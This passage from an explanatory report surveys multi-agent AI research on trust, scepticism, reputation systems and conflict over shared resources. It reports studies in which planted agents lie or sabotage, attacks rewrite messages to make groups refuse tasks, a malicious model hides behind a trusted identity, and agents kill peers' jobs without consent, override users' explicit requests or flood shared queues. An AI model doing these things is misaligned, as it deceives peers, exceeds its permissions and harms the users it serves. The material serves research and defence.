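The right answer spreads if this is above 1, which happens when

c < γ / (γ + a).

If γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is 0.55, so the right answer dies out in a group that withholds 65% of its dissent. If a is 0.2, the limit rises to 0.75 and the same group recovers. A group can therefore withhold more dissent and still recover when its agents adopt the majority's view less readily.

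Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept disagreement to themselves less often than the two non-reasoning models but more readily adopted the majority's answer. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. Reasoning models also mostly revealed notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, revealed the decisive notes more often. It was worse at using them but still gained more from discussion.

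In a follow-up, the researchers forced agents running on four models to state their private answers publicly. Only GPT-4o-mini benefited, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Telling those three to answer honestly would probably help little.

The private answers may not be what the models "really" think. The agents also couldn't explain why a note mattered, only reveal it, so this is a poor test of whether arguing for a fact helps.

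### Facts that agents hear and discount

A cleaner test of under-trust is to tell a group which member knows best and see whether it listens. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams of four small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In two of the tasks, teams ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire at sea. A third task was a version of the student election. The researchers either gave the expert information to one agent or divided it among the agents.

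The table shows how much larger the team's error was than that of an expert working alone. Zero would mean the team did as well as the expert.

| Task | Expert not named | Expert named |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing, one expert | 79% | 82% |
| Fire at sea, one expert | 56% | 59% |
| Student election, one expert | 99% | 74% |
| Student election, knowledge divided | 66% | 17% |

Naming the expert made no real difference in the survival tasks, so identifying who knew best was not the teams' main problem there. Naming experts seems to have helped when each agent was the expert on a different candidate, but the 17% has a standard error of 18 points.

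In the transcript of one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged this argument but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon and election tasks, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 between compromise and the size of the gap. Teams whose expert gave way also did worse, so the expert was partly at fault for not pressing its case.

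The paper's most prominent figure, that teams fall short of their best member by up to 41.1%, needs some care because it comes from a separate test of stronger models on exam-style questions, where "best member" means whichever model is right on each question. By that definition, the best member scores 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while the team scored 28% and the best single model scored 29%. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, it scored 36%. With this help, teams beat their best single model on four of the five question sets. Stronger models therefore seem to make some use of a named expert, though each set had only 100 questions.

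Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied how groups of agents fare when one witness is reliable and another lies. Five agents each saw part of an object's movements and had to work out where it ended up. Two of them saw the last move. The researchers ran 120 stories with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. When everyone was honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two witnesses lied, this fell to 14.2%, not counting the liar's vote.

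The other witness still told the truth. The remaining three agents heard it and mentioned both accounts about equally often, but they discounted the true one. By the last round, 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's location and only 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's.

The agents also had enough evidence. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the would-be liar gave no testimony and left before the discussion, and the other four agents found the right place in 93 of 120 runs. When the liar gave its false account and then left, they found it in only 37. Because the liar and the honest witness contradicted each other, trusting the liar too much also meant trusting the honest witness too little.

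### Can one scepticism setting fix both failures?

Anthropic argues that no simple dial can fix both credulity towards liars and failure on hidden profiles, because turning it to fix one will worsen the other. The argument relies on three premises:

1. Agents that believe liars trust too much, and groups that fail hidden profiles trust too little.
2. The dial changes how readily an agent believes all its peers, whoever they are.
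3. Making an agent less ready to believe its peers makes it reject more true reports as well as more false ones.

Imagine an agent that accepts 90% of true reports and 40% of false ones. Making it stricter lowers these figures to 70% and 15%. If it instead gets better knowledge of its sources, it still accepts 90% of true reports but only 15% of false ones. In the last two columns, both rejecting a true report and accepting a false one count as mistakes.

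| Agent | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | Mistakes per 100 reports if 20 are false | Mistakes per 100 reports if 50 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 40% | 16 | 25 |
| Stricter | 70% | 15% | 27 | 22.5 |
| Better informed | 90% | 15% | 11 | 12.5 |

If both mistakes cost the same, strictness pays only when more than 44% of reports are false. Better information helps in either case.

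Signal detection theory, from psychology, gives a precise way to distinguish a stricter agent from a better-informed one. Suppose an agent accepts every report that seems credible enough to pass a cut-off. True reports seem more credible than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap. If credibility follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart for both the original agent and the stricter one, so the stricter agent has raised its cut-off without getting better at telling true reports from false ones. For the better-informed agent, the averages are 2.3 standard deviations apart.

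Training experiments show the same contrast. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained some models only to resist bad arguments and others to resist bad arguments and accept good ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

| Training | Kept a right answer when a peer argued for a wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer when a peer argued for the right one |
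|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% |
| Resist only | 55% | 19% |
| Resist and accept | 62% | 60% |

Training only for resistance made models less open to correction, as Anthropic's dial did, while balanced training generally improved resistance without reducing openness. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, balanced training raised resistance from 55% to 80% and openness from 62% to 69%. Mistral-7B became much more resistant but slightly less open to correction.

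Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained 8B model switched answers when it assigned the other answer a higher probability than its own. That works for trivia questions, where the model has some relevant knowledge. It may not work for a hidden profile, where all the information an agent starts with makes the wrong option look more probable.

Mythos 5 did best on both of Anthropic's tests, the lying scout and the hidden profile. If Claude models differed only in how sceptical they were, the model that best resisted the liar should have done badly on hidden profiles. Its results suggest that getting better at telling reliable agents from unreliable ones can reduce both misplaced trust and unwarranted distrust, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim that adjusting scepticism alone can't. But Mythos 5 may also have done well on hidden profiles because its agents volunteered more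 facts, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they did.

Other models do show the trade-off. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, Grok-4.5 groups did best of the three when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied. The researchers also added three observers to the discussion, none of whom had seen the object move. This cut wrong majorities by 90%, but it also made right majorities rarer. The observers mostly replaced wrong answers with uncertainty, much as a general increase in scepticism would. This is useful if a wrong answer is much worse than none.

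Adjusting an agent's overall level of caution is the right remedy when it can tell reliable partners from unreliable ones but has its cut-off in the wrong place. Chu and Huang found such a case when models had to choose a contract for a partner. The basic contract was best after the partner had succeeded, and one that tied pay to performance was best after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a still more protective one, with a guaranteed result, after a failure. Both models were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they were one step too cautious each time, so making them less cautious overall would have corrected both choices.

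The weakest part of Anthropic's argument is its premise that both failures are errors of trust. If hidden-profile groups fail mainly because nobody mentions the decisive facts, as in HiddenBench, making agents more trusting won't help much and could even do harm. In the hiring example, the three colleagues who favour Blake all rely on the same three facts, so their votes add almost nothing to what the fourth agent already knows. That agent should believe its colleagues' facts but give their votes little weight. Trusting an apparent consensus less would help here, just as trusting the liar less helps in the scout experiment.

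Encouraging disagreement can help one model and hurt another. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to act as a dissenter, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%.

Giving agents better knowledge of their sources is more promising, and models can learn at least some of it from a peer's record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models could use past interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam-style questions. But the teams studied by Pappu and colleagues knew who the expert was on the Moon task and still compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's.

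## Learning from experience whom to trust

An agent that works with the same peers for weeks can compare what they told it with what turned out to be true, and adjust how often it checks each of them. Chen's survival game tests whether language models do this without special training.

### The escape-room experiment

In this game, each agent gets a simple arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers make up the password. Agents A, B and C run on the model under test. Agent D is a script that answers correctly or incorrectly on a schedule Chen chose in advance.

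Each agent starts a game with four coins. In every round, it can pass, pay a coin to see and solve a teammate's puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and each scores the number of coins it has left. Agents that die, whether from a wrong password or from a round without a submission, score zero.

Nobody tells the agents when D makes a mistake. They can see who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself. They can infer a mistake if a teammate solves D's puzzle and gets a different result, which appears as a rival entry, or if somebody submits a password and dies.

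Agents normally carry a written summary from one game to the next, but the memoryless versions do not. The table shows the average total number of checks that A, B and C make per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
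| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models checked a reliable team 58% to 85% less than they did without memory. GPT-5.4-mini's drop was smaller, and Flash's was too small to distinguish from chance.

Checking D less explains little of this drop. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its checks at D, or about 0.2 per game, so D can account for at most 0.2 of its total drop of 2.4. The rest came from checking the other teammates less. The drop is therefore better evidence of trust in a whole team than of trust in one proven partner.

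The models reacted differently when D made a mistake in the first game and was right in the next ten. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro singled out D, aiming 48% and 28% of their checks at it, compared with 7% and 3% without memory. Opus rechecked the whole team, making about 0.4 more checks of D per game than when D was always right, and about 0.4 more of the others. Chen reports that the Claude models all did this, but Sonnet checked no more than if D had never been wrong.

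Both Claude models did check more when D failed in games 4 and 5 after a clean start. When D failed in the first two games, they aimed more than half of their later checks at D. So they can single out a culprit too, but one early mistake isn't enough to make them do so.

Two mistakes by D left more suspicion when they were close together than when they were far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after mistakes in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when the mistakes came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Part of the difference for Opus may arise because the average for the spread-out schedule includes three games before D's second mistake, but that can't explain the difference for Sonnet.

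An agent that only counted mistakes would be equally suspicious whether they came in a row or spread out, and one that gave more weight to recent events would be more suspicious after the spread-out mistakes. Chen suggests that the agents remember a story instead of a count, and that two mistakes in a row make a better story. This is plausible because the agents' memory is a written summary, but Chen did not test it.

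### Why indecision killed Flash's agents

An agent that spends a round checking can't submit a password in that round. If all its teammates also check or pass, one member of the team dies. An agent in a full team survives two such rounds with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

In the series where D made mistakes, Flash teams averaged 5.6 checks and 0.86 submissions per game, while GPT-5.1 teams averaged 1.9 checks and 1.7 submissions. Only 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Random elimination caused 99% of the Flash deaths, and wrong passwords caused 1%.

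The 99% looks less remarkable beside the other models' figures. Random elimination caused most deaths for every model, with GPT-5.1 lowest at 68%, and a model that rarely submits a password will rarely die from a wrong one. Chen also chose the rule that penalizes delay. If waiting had carried no penalty and models had died only from submitting wrong passwords, Flash's caution might have been the best policy.

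The coin scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.1 scored highest under every schedule, but the score is the number of unspent coins, which gives an advantage to models that check less. Survival is a fairer comparison. Opus and Sonnet checked about 45% more than GPT-5.1, which lowered their coin scores, but they survived almost exactly as often.

The best policy also depended on how reliable D was. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Sonnet when D was always right (3.79 against 3.08), but lower after D made two early mistakes (1.92 against 2.71). Some of these differences are probably noise, because Chen ran only five series per model with a perfect D and ten for each schedule with mistakes. Flash, for example, scored higher when D made a mistake (1.17) than when D was perfect (0.86), which is hard to explain except as noise.

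Fewer checks also don't show that a model's trust is calibrated, because when D is always right, a model that stops checking for a bad reason looks just as good as one that has learned from D's record. The arithmetic puzzles make checking unusually easy, since an agent that pays a coin almost certainly learns the truth. In contrast, checking a colleague's security audit could take as long as the audit and still miss the error.

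### Asking a model whether it trusts

A questionnaire would take much less work than running hundreds of games. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers would be meaningful. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, with the same model on both sides of each conversation.

The researchers first tried to build trust between two agents. In some runs the agents made small talk for three turns, in others they received a ready-made friendly conversation, and in others a system prompt told one agent that the other was, for instance, a long-term collaborator. The researchers then measured trust in three ways:

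- The agent answered 18 questions from a scale that psychologists use for close relationships, such as whether the partner is thoroughly dependable.
- It decided how much of a budget of up to $100,000 to invest with its partner.
- It heard an argument against its usual answer to a contentious question, and the researchers recorded whether it switched.

Friendly preparation made all three models easier to persuade, even though the arguments were word-for-word the same. But the preparations that most raised trust on the questionnaire were not those that most increased persuasion. Across preparations, the correlation between stated trust and the behavioural measures ranged from weak to strongly negative. For example, small talk barely changed DeepSeek's questionnaire answers but made it much easier to persuade.

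The negative correlations compare ways of building trust, so they don't show that an agent that reports more trust will rely on its partner less. The two behavioural measures also gave conflicting results. Small talk combined with a trusting system prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will check its peers should therefore measure that directly.

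Agents' stated reasons can still match their behaviour. Chen quotes an Opus agent that said it did not check because it had seen a reliable pattern over games 3 to 10. That agent had a real record to describe, whereas the agents in Buyl and colleagues' study had only pleasant conversation, which is not evidence of reliability.

### Turning a record into a number

Software can also keep the record for the agent. The beta reputation system, which dates from 2002, estimates a peer's reliability from its past right and wrong reports:

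estimated reliability = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

If every level of reliability between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start, probability theory gives a stranger an estimated reliability of 0.5. A peer with 18 right reports and 2 wrong ones gets 19/22, or about 0.86.

In the web-shop example, the release agent should stop checking the payments agent when its reliability reaches 0.975, which takes 38 reports without a mistake by this formula. Many reputation systems also let old evidence fade, because peers change. If every new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the total weight never exceeds 10 reports, and even a perfect peer never scores above 11/12, or about 0.917. The release agent would then never stop checking, because a record that adapts this quickly can't justify the level of trust needed when mistakes are expensive.

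The formula also gives a rough test of whether the escape-room agents were calibrated. Suppose an agent has four coins and doubts only D's answer. If it submits without checking, it can expect to keep 4 × p coins on average, where p is D's reliability. If it checks first, it keeps 3. Ignoring the danger of delay, checking is the better choice only when p is below 0.75.

If D is always right, its estimated reliability reaches 0.75 after two games. If D makes a mistake in the first game, it then needs five right answers to reach 0.75. After two mistakes it needs eight, so a check is still worthwhile in game 10 under either two-mistake schedule. One check per game is enough, because the others can see its result. Sonnet checked D about 1.2 times per game after the clustered mistakes and 0.5 times after the spread-out ones. By this standard, Sonnet was about as suspicious as it should have been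 after the clustered mistakes, but it forgave the spread-out ones too quickly. An agent that starts out expecting D to be good at arithmetic would need fewer right answers to trust it.

### Knowing whom to trust, and acting on it

An accurate estimate helps only if the agent uses it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 20 successive negotiations among the same five agents. The agents bargain over five issues, such as a project's budget and location, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. In each negotiation, at least one possible deal is acceptable to all four honest agents, so they can always outvote the saboteur.

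After each negotiation, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness. In one version, they reported good and bad behaviour, and the beta formula turned these reports into a score. In another, they followed a fixed rubric, and in a third, they used their own criteria. With every method, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. The beta formula was never the best method, but it was the most consistent across models.

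The scores alone did not reliably lead to more deals. Agents rejected acceptable offers from peers they trusted because they hoped for something better. Some also reasoned that their vote made no difference because the saboteur would reject the deal anyway, even though the deal could pass without the saboteur.

Instructions on how to use the scores helped one model considerably. In one setting, Grok-4.1-Fast agents reached a deal in 45.5% of negotiations without scores and 68.5% with scores and instructions. With the same instructions and random scores, they reached a deal in 55.5%, so accurate scores account for about 13 of the 23 percentage points gained. When the researchers gave scores from agents without instructions to agents with instructions, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the scoring method, so the agents without instructions had known enough to reach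 more deals.

Gemini-2.5-Flash judged its peers most accurately but gained less, and in the setting with more hard bargainers it gained nothing measurable. Sarker and colleagues focus on these two of the six models they tested because the other four either agreed nearly every time or often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. Still, the result is consistent with the behavior of the Moon-landing teams that knew who their expert was and compromised anyway.

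### Epistemic Context Learning

*Epistemic Context Learning* addresses both problems by making the model judge its peers before it sees their current answers. The method came out of a failed attempt in which the researchers trained small models to answer questions with the help of two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. The models improved, but when the peers showed their reasoning, swapping the two on the final question hardly changed accuracy. The models had learned to pick the more convincing argument and mostly ignored the peers' track records.

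The full method has two stages:

1. The model reads five past questions and each peer's answers to them. It writes a summary of how reliable each peer is and, in one version, names the best one. It cannot yet see the current question.
2. The model reads its own summary, the current question and the peers' answers to it, but no longer the history. It then gives its answer.

The history shows what each peer answered but not which answers were right, so the model has to grade the answers itself. This works better on easier questions. Guessing would identify the best of four peers 25% of the time. A trained Qwen 3-4B, a small model, did so 97% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, but 52.5% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

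For the small models, the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They gave the model one reward for naming the reliable peer in the first stage and another for answering correctly in the second. The table shows how much each part mattered for Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics problems with two peers.

| Training | Peers give answers only | Peers also show reasoning |
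|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the right answer | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| One stage, with added reward for naming the reliable peer | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| Two stages, reward for the right answer | 75.7% | 94.6% |
| Two stages, with added reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 100.0% |

Rewarding the model for naming the reliable peer was harmful in the one-stage version, because the model could guess the peer's identity from the current answers without using the record. Hiding the current question prevents this.

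In the main tests, one of four peers was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. With the peers' reasoning visible, Qwen 3-4B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Pro with the history and 78.9% without it. It also beat a model about eight times its size, which scored 81.1% without the history. Most of the improvement came from the two-stage procedure, because Qwen 3-4B also scored 90.0% with it before any training. Training helped more on GPQA, where it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%.

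Gains were smaller when the peers were ordinary models trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash even fell from 92.5% to 85.0% on GPQA, a difference of three questions on a 40-question test (the MMLU-Pro test had 90). The model also had little to learn from its strongest peer, which was another copy of itself.

An agent that relies on its peers' track records does worse when a reliable peer starts giving wrong answers. The researchers tested this by making the historically reliable peer wrong and an unreliable one right. On MMLU-Pro with answers only, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 96.7% to 46.7%. It scored 84.4% without the history, so the record raised its score by 12.3 points when the trusted peer was right and lowered it by 37.7 when the peers swapped. At those rates, using the record improves accuracy overall as long as the peers swap on fewer than about one question in four. GPT-5-mini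 lost only 4.5 points in the same test, but it had also gained only about one point from the record.

Performance was worse still when every peer was wrong. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash scores 90% on GPQA, but it scored 35% when all its peers misled it, including the one it had named most reliable. Giving the model its own independent answer alongside the peers' answers raised its score to 55%. An agent that can solve a problem itself should probably do so before hearing from other agents, although this takes more computation.

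### Judging messages by a model's attention

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds the record from an automatic test of each message. When a language model reads text, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier word influences the next step. The researchers found that untrustworthy messages produce different attention patterns from ordinary ones, even when the model fails to identify a problem when asked.

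The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, most of which had exactly one fault: a factual error, a contradiction, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording or poor writing. A small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, read each message, and they recorded the average attention from each of its 32 heads. For each fault, they then fitted a simple statistical formula that converts those 32 numbers into the probability that a message has that fault. If the probability of any fault exceeds the threshold for that fault, the message does not reach its recipient.

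The filter caught 77% to 90% of the messages in four kinds of attack. When there was no attack, it wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages in most tests. One attack rewrites messages to make a group refuse its task. In a group of four connected agents working on physics questions, the filter cut this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. The other three attacks try to make the group give wrong answers. The filter reduced the error rate under those attacks from between 64% and 75% to between 47% and 49%, close to the 43% error rate with the filter and no attack.

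The system also tracks how often each agent's messages are flagged and removes any agent with more than 80% flagged over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every attacker without removing an innocent agent, but the attackers misbehaved constantly. Suppose an agent lies half the time, and the filter flags 85% of its lies and 8% of its honest messages. On average, 46.5% of the agent's messages would be flagged, so it would almost certainly stay.

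He and colleagues argue that the record would also expose an agent that behaves well for a while and then attacks. They did not test this, and the 80% rule makes it doubtful. If the agent sends one message per query, the system removes it only after the message filter has flagged 17 of its last 20 messages. Until then, the filter would have to stop the attack.

The filter is weakest at judging factual accuracy. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 91% of factual errors but also 33% of messages without one, so the researchers send uncertain cases to another model that can search the web. Neither the filter nor the second model would help the web shop much, because "All payment tests pass" is clear, relevant and well written even when it is false, and a web search can't reveal the results of a company's private tests.

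### When a good record misleads

A single overall score hides differences between tasks, so *AgentReputation* (2026) recommends rating an agent's debugging separately from its security audits. But separate ratings take longer to earn. If an agent needs 38 flawless reports for each kind of task, it needs 190 for five kinds.

An agent's record can also remain in use after the agent has been replaced. If the payments team switches to a cheaper model and keeps the agent's name, the release agent will trust the new model because of the old one's work. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such a swap as a security threat, since an attacker could put a malicious model behind a trusted identity. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with replaced code. One remedy is to attach the record to a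 particular version of the model and its instructions, and to reset it at least partly when either changes.

A new copy of a well-tested model has no track record of its own. Evidence of the model's competence should carry over to the copy, but evidence of its honesty may not if the copy has different instructions.

Because identities are easy to create, a dishonest agent can also fake a good track record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another until it looks like a widely used and well-reviewed partner. The paper proposes tying every identity to a verified person who is responsible for it, so that other agents can see when several identities belong to the same person.

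## How agents come to fight over shared resources

Agents often need the same machine, file or budget, so they can interfere with one another even when they judge each other's reliability perfectly. An agent that overwrites another agent's file once may not know that the other agent exists. In a turf war, each agent keeps undoing the other's work in response to what the other did last.

Several other failures can look the same to an engineer who finds only that a job has died. The table gives an example of each from the web shop.

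| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Accidental interference | The release agent and the payments agent edit the same settings file at once, and the later save erases the earlier one. |
| Congestion | Forty agents start tests on machines that can run ten. |
| Deadlock | The release agent holds the test server and waits for the database, while the payments agent holds the database and waits for the test server. |
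| Collusion | Two agents pass the test server back and forth so that a third never gets it. |
| Outside attack | An intruder with no job at the shop deletes the new checkout page. |
| Turf war | The release agent installs the new page, the payments agent restores the old one, and each starts locking the other out. |

Agents often interfere with each other by accident. *CoAgent* (2026), which proposes a way to stop agents from corrupting shared data, cites an audit of over 200 records of agent teams at work. The audit attributed more than a third of the failures to misalignment between agents, including cases where they acted on the same resource without knowing about each other.

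An accident like this can start a turf war if an agent mistakes it for hostility. Locking the other agent out would protect the shop from an intruder, but if the other agent is a colleague, it stops work that somebody at the shop ordered.

### Scarce resources and incompatible orders

Adding capacity resolves conflicts over scarce resources, but not conflicts between incompatible orders. If the release agent and the payments agent both need the only test server, a second server lets both finish. If one team wants the new checkout page live tonight and another wants the old one, no number of servers will satisfy both. Anthropic's code-migration experiment, with its three rival rewrites of one program, tested incompatible orders, while most other studies have tested scarcity.

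When agents share a scarce resource, the wording of their orders can make it impossible for all of them to obey. Suppose four agents share a budget that covers a third of their work. All four can obey "finish your most important jobs if the budget allows", but they can't all obey "finish every job tonight".

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), which applies its methods to a power grid, lists the usual causes of conflict as misaligned goals, scarcity, partial information, divided authority and bad timing. An agent in a conflict may not know which of these caused it, because any of them could produce the same effect, such as a job disappearing from a queue.

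### Overloading a shared system

Agents can overload a shared resource without touching each other's work. In one experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed, so it is unclear how much work the excess requests prevented.

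Each agent may have had a good reason to send extra requests. If a system picks at random among the requests it receives, an agent that sends twice as many as each of its peers gets, on average, twice as many slots. Once they all double their requests, each agent's share is the same as before, and the system has twice as many requests to handle.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a similar incentive into a test with five agents. A server has 20 units of computing power per round, and each agent asks for between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server cuts everyone's share:

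amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents ask for 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 and the others still ask for 4, the requests total 24, so the one asking for 8 gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2. Whatever the others do, an agent gets the most computing power by asking for 8, so five agents that each try to maximize their own share end up with half of what they would get if they all asked for 4.

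The researchers told some groups of agents to put their own tasks first, told others to put avoiding overload first, and gave a third set both goals without ranking them. All three versions led to overload, although the agents saw a report on the cuts after every round. Overload was worst when agents put their own tasks first, but the size of that difference is uncertain because there were only three repetitions of each version.

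Agents that think alike can also crowd one resource when each would do better elsewhere. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs per round and the smaller one two. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger one. The ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all went back to the larger one. A group that split up sensibly could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds, but these groups finished only 14 in three.

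In another test, the larger server had recovered from a failure and nine agents still had jobs to submit. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew that recovery was possible and saw proof that the server was working again, all nine chose it in each of 24 runs. Only six of the nine jobs went through each time, and the smaller server stood idle. Any one agent could have raised its chance of success from two-thirds to certainty by switching to the smaller server, so the group would have done better if its members had weighed their own interests more carefully. Ezaki and colleagues also gave agents numbers without saying what they were for. With GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out better than groups whose members all had the same one. This suggests that identical inputs caused much of the crowding.

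Agents can also get stuck waiting for one another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a classic puzzle in which five diners sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and could not send messages, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random had a rate of 13%.

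These rates are probably higher than an engineer would expect, because the researchers counted a run as deadlocked if all the forks were taken and nobody could eat for even one step. One round of messages before each move barely helped the Gemini agents, which still had a deadlock rate of 87%. With three rounds, none of their 20 runs deadlocked. The agents could agree on who should go first only if they had time to respond to each other's plans.

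*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) also found that language models overloaded a resource more often than random choice did. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, but the comparison did not control for all other differences. If three agents share a resource that can serve one, and each requests it at random a third of the time, they overload it in only 26% of rounds and leave it unused in another 30%. The agents in the study never communicated, and the "tribes" in the paper's subtitle are statistical groupings of agents that behaved alike.

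### When each person has their own agent

In practice, agents that share a resource will often work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings:

- Researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models.
- Programmers tried to get their changes into a release before a deadline.
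- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups of people placed a joint food order or made a joint booking.

The table gives results for teams that could exchange messages. For the research budget and the software release, it shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

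| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of this shortfall arose without any fighting. In the research-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team. Demand for tokens far exceeded the budget, and no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

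GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank a peer's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. These counts rely on a Claude model to judge whether the peer had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

Episodes with such takeovers usually had higher group scores than episodes of the same scenario without them. This may be because killing an unimportant job frees tokens for an important one. The owner of the killed job would still have reason to complain, so a good group score doesn't show that the agents got along.

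In the joint orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode another user's explicit request in 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model. Many of the lost requests look more like accidents than hostility. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but it had seen the message before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Unread messages explain only part of the problem, because the agent honoured requests it had seen just 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those it had not.

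Overuse does more lasting damage when a resource has to renew itself. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, had four agents share a fish stock, a pasture or a polluted environment for up to 12 rounds. They gave one agent a plan for behaving badly, such as taking as much as possible or threatening the others. In their main result, cooperative groups always lasted all 12 rounds, while one uncooperative agent could destroy the resource within one to seven.

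The first half of that is true only of the two GPT models. Cooperative groups of Llama 3.3 70B agents lasted the full 12 rounds in 20% of runs, and those of Mistral 7B agents never did. Weaker models could therefore ruin the resource without a saboteur. The researchers told one agent to misbehave, so the study measures how fragile groups are and provides little evidence about how often agents turn on each other unprompted.

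One of the plans was to punish overfishing. In one example, the agent fishes moderately and warns that if anyone takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 in every later round. When a peer takes 15, the agent carries out the threat. Punishment did the least damage of all the plans on average, because the agent overfishes only after someone else does. But a single honest mistake would also trigger the punishment, with disastrous results.

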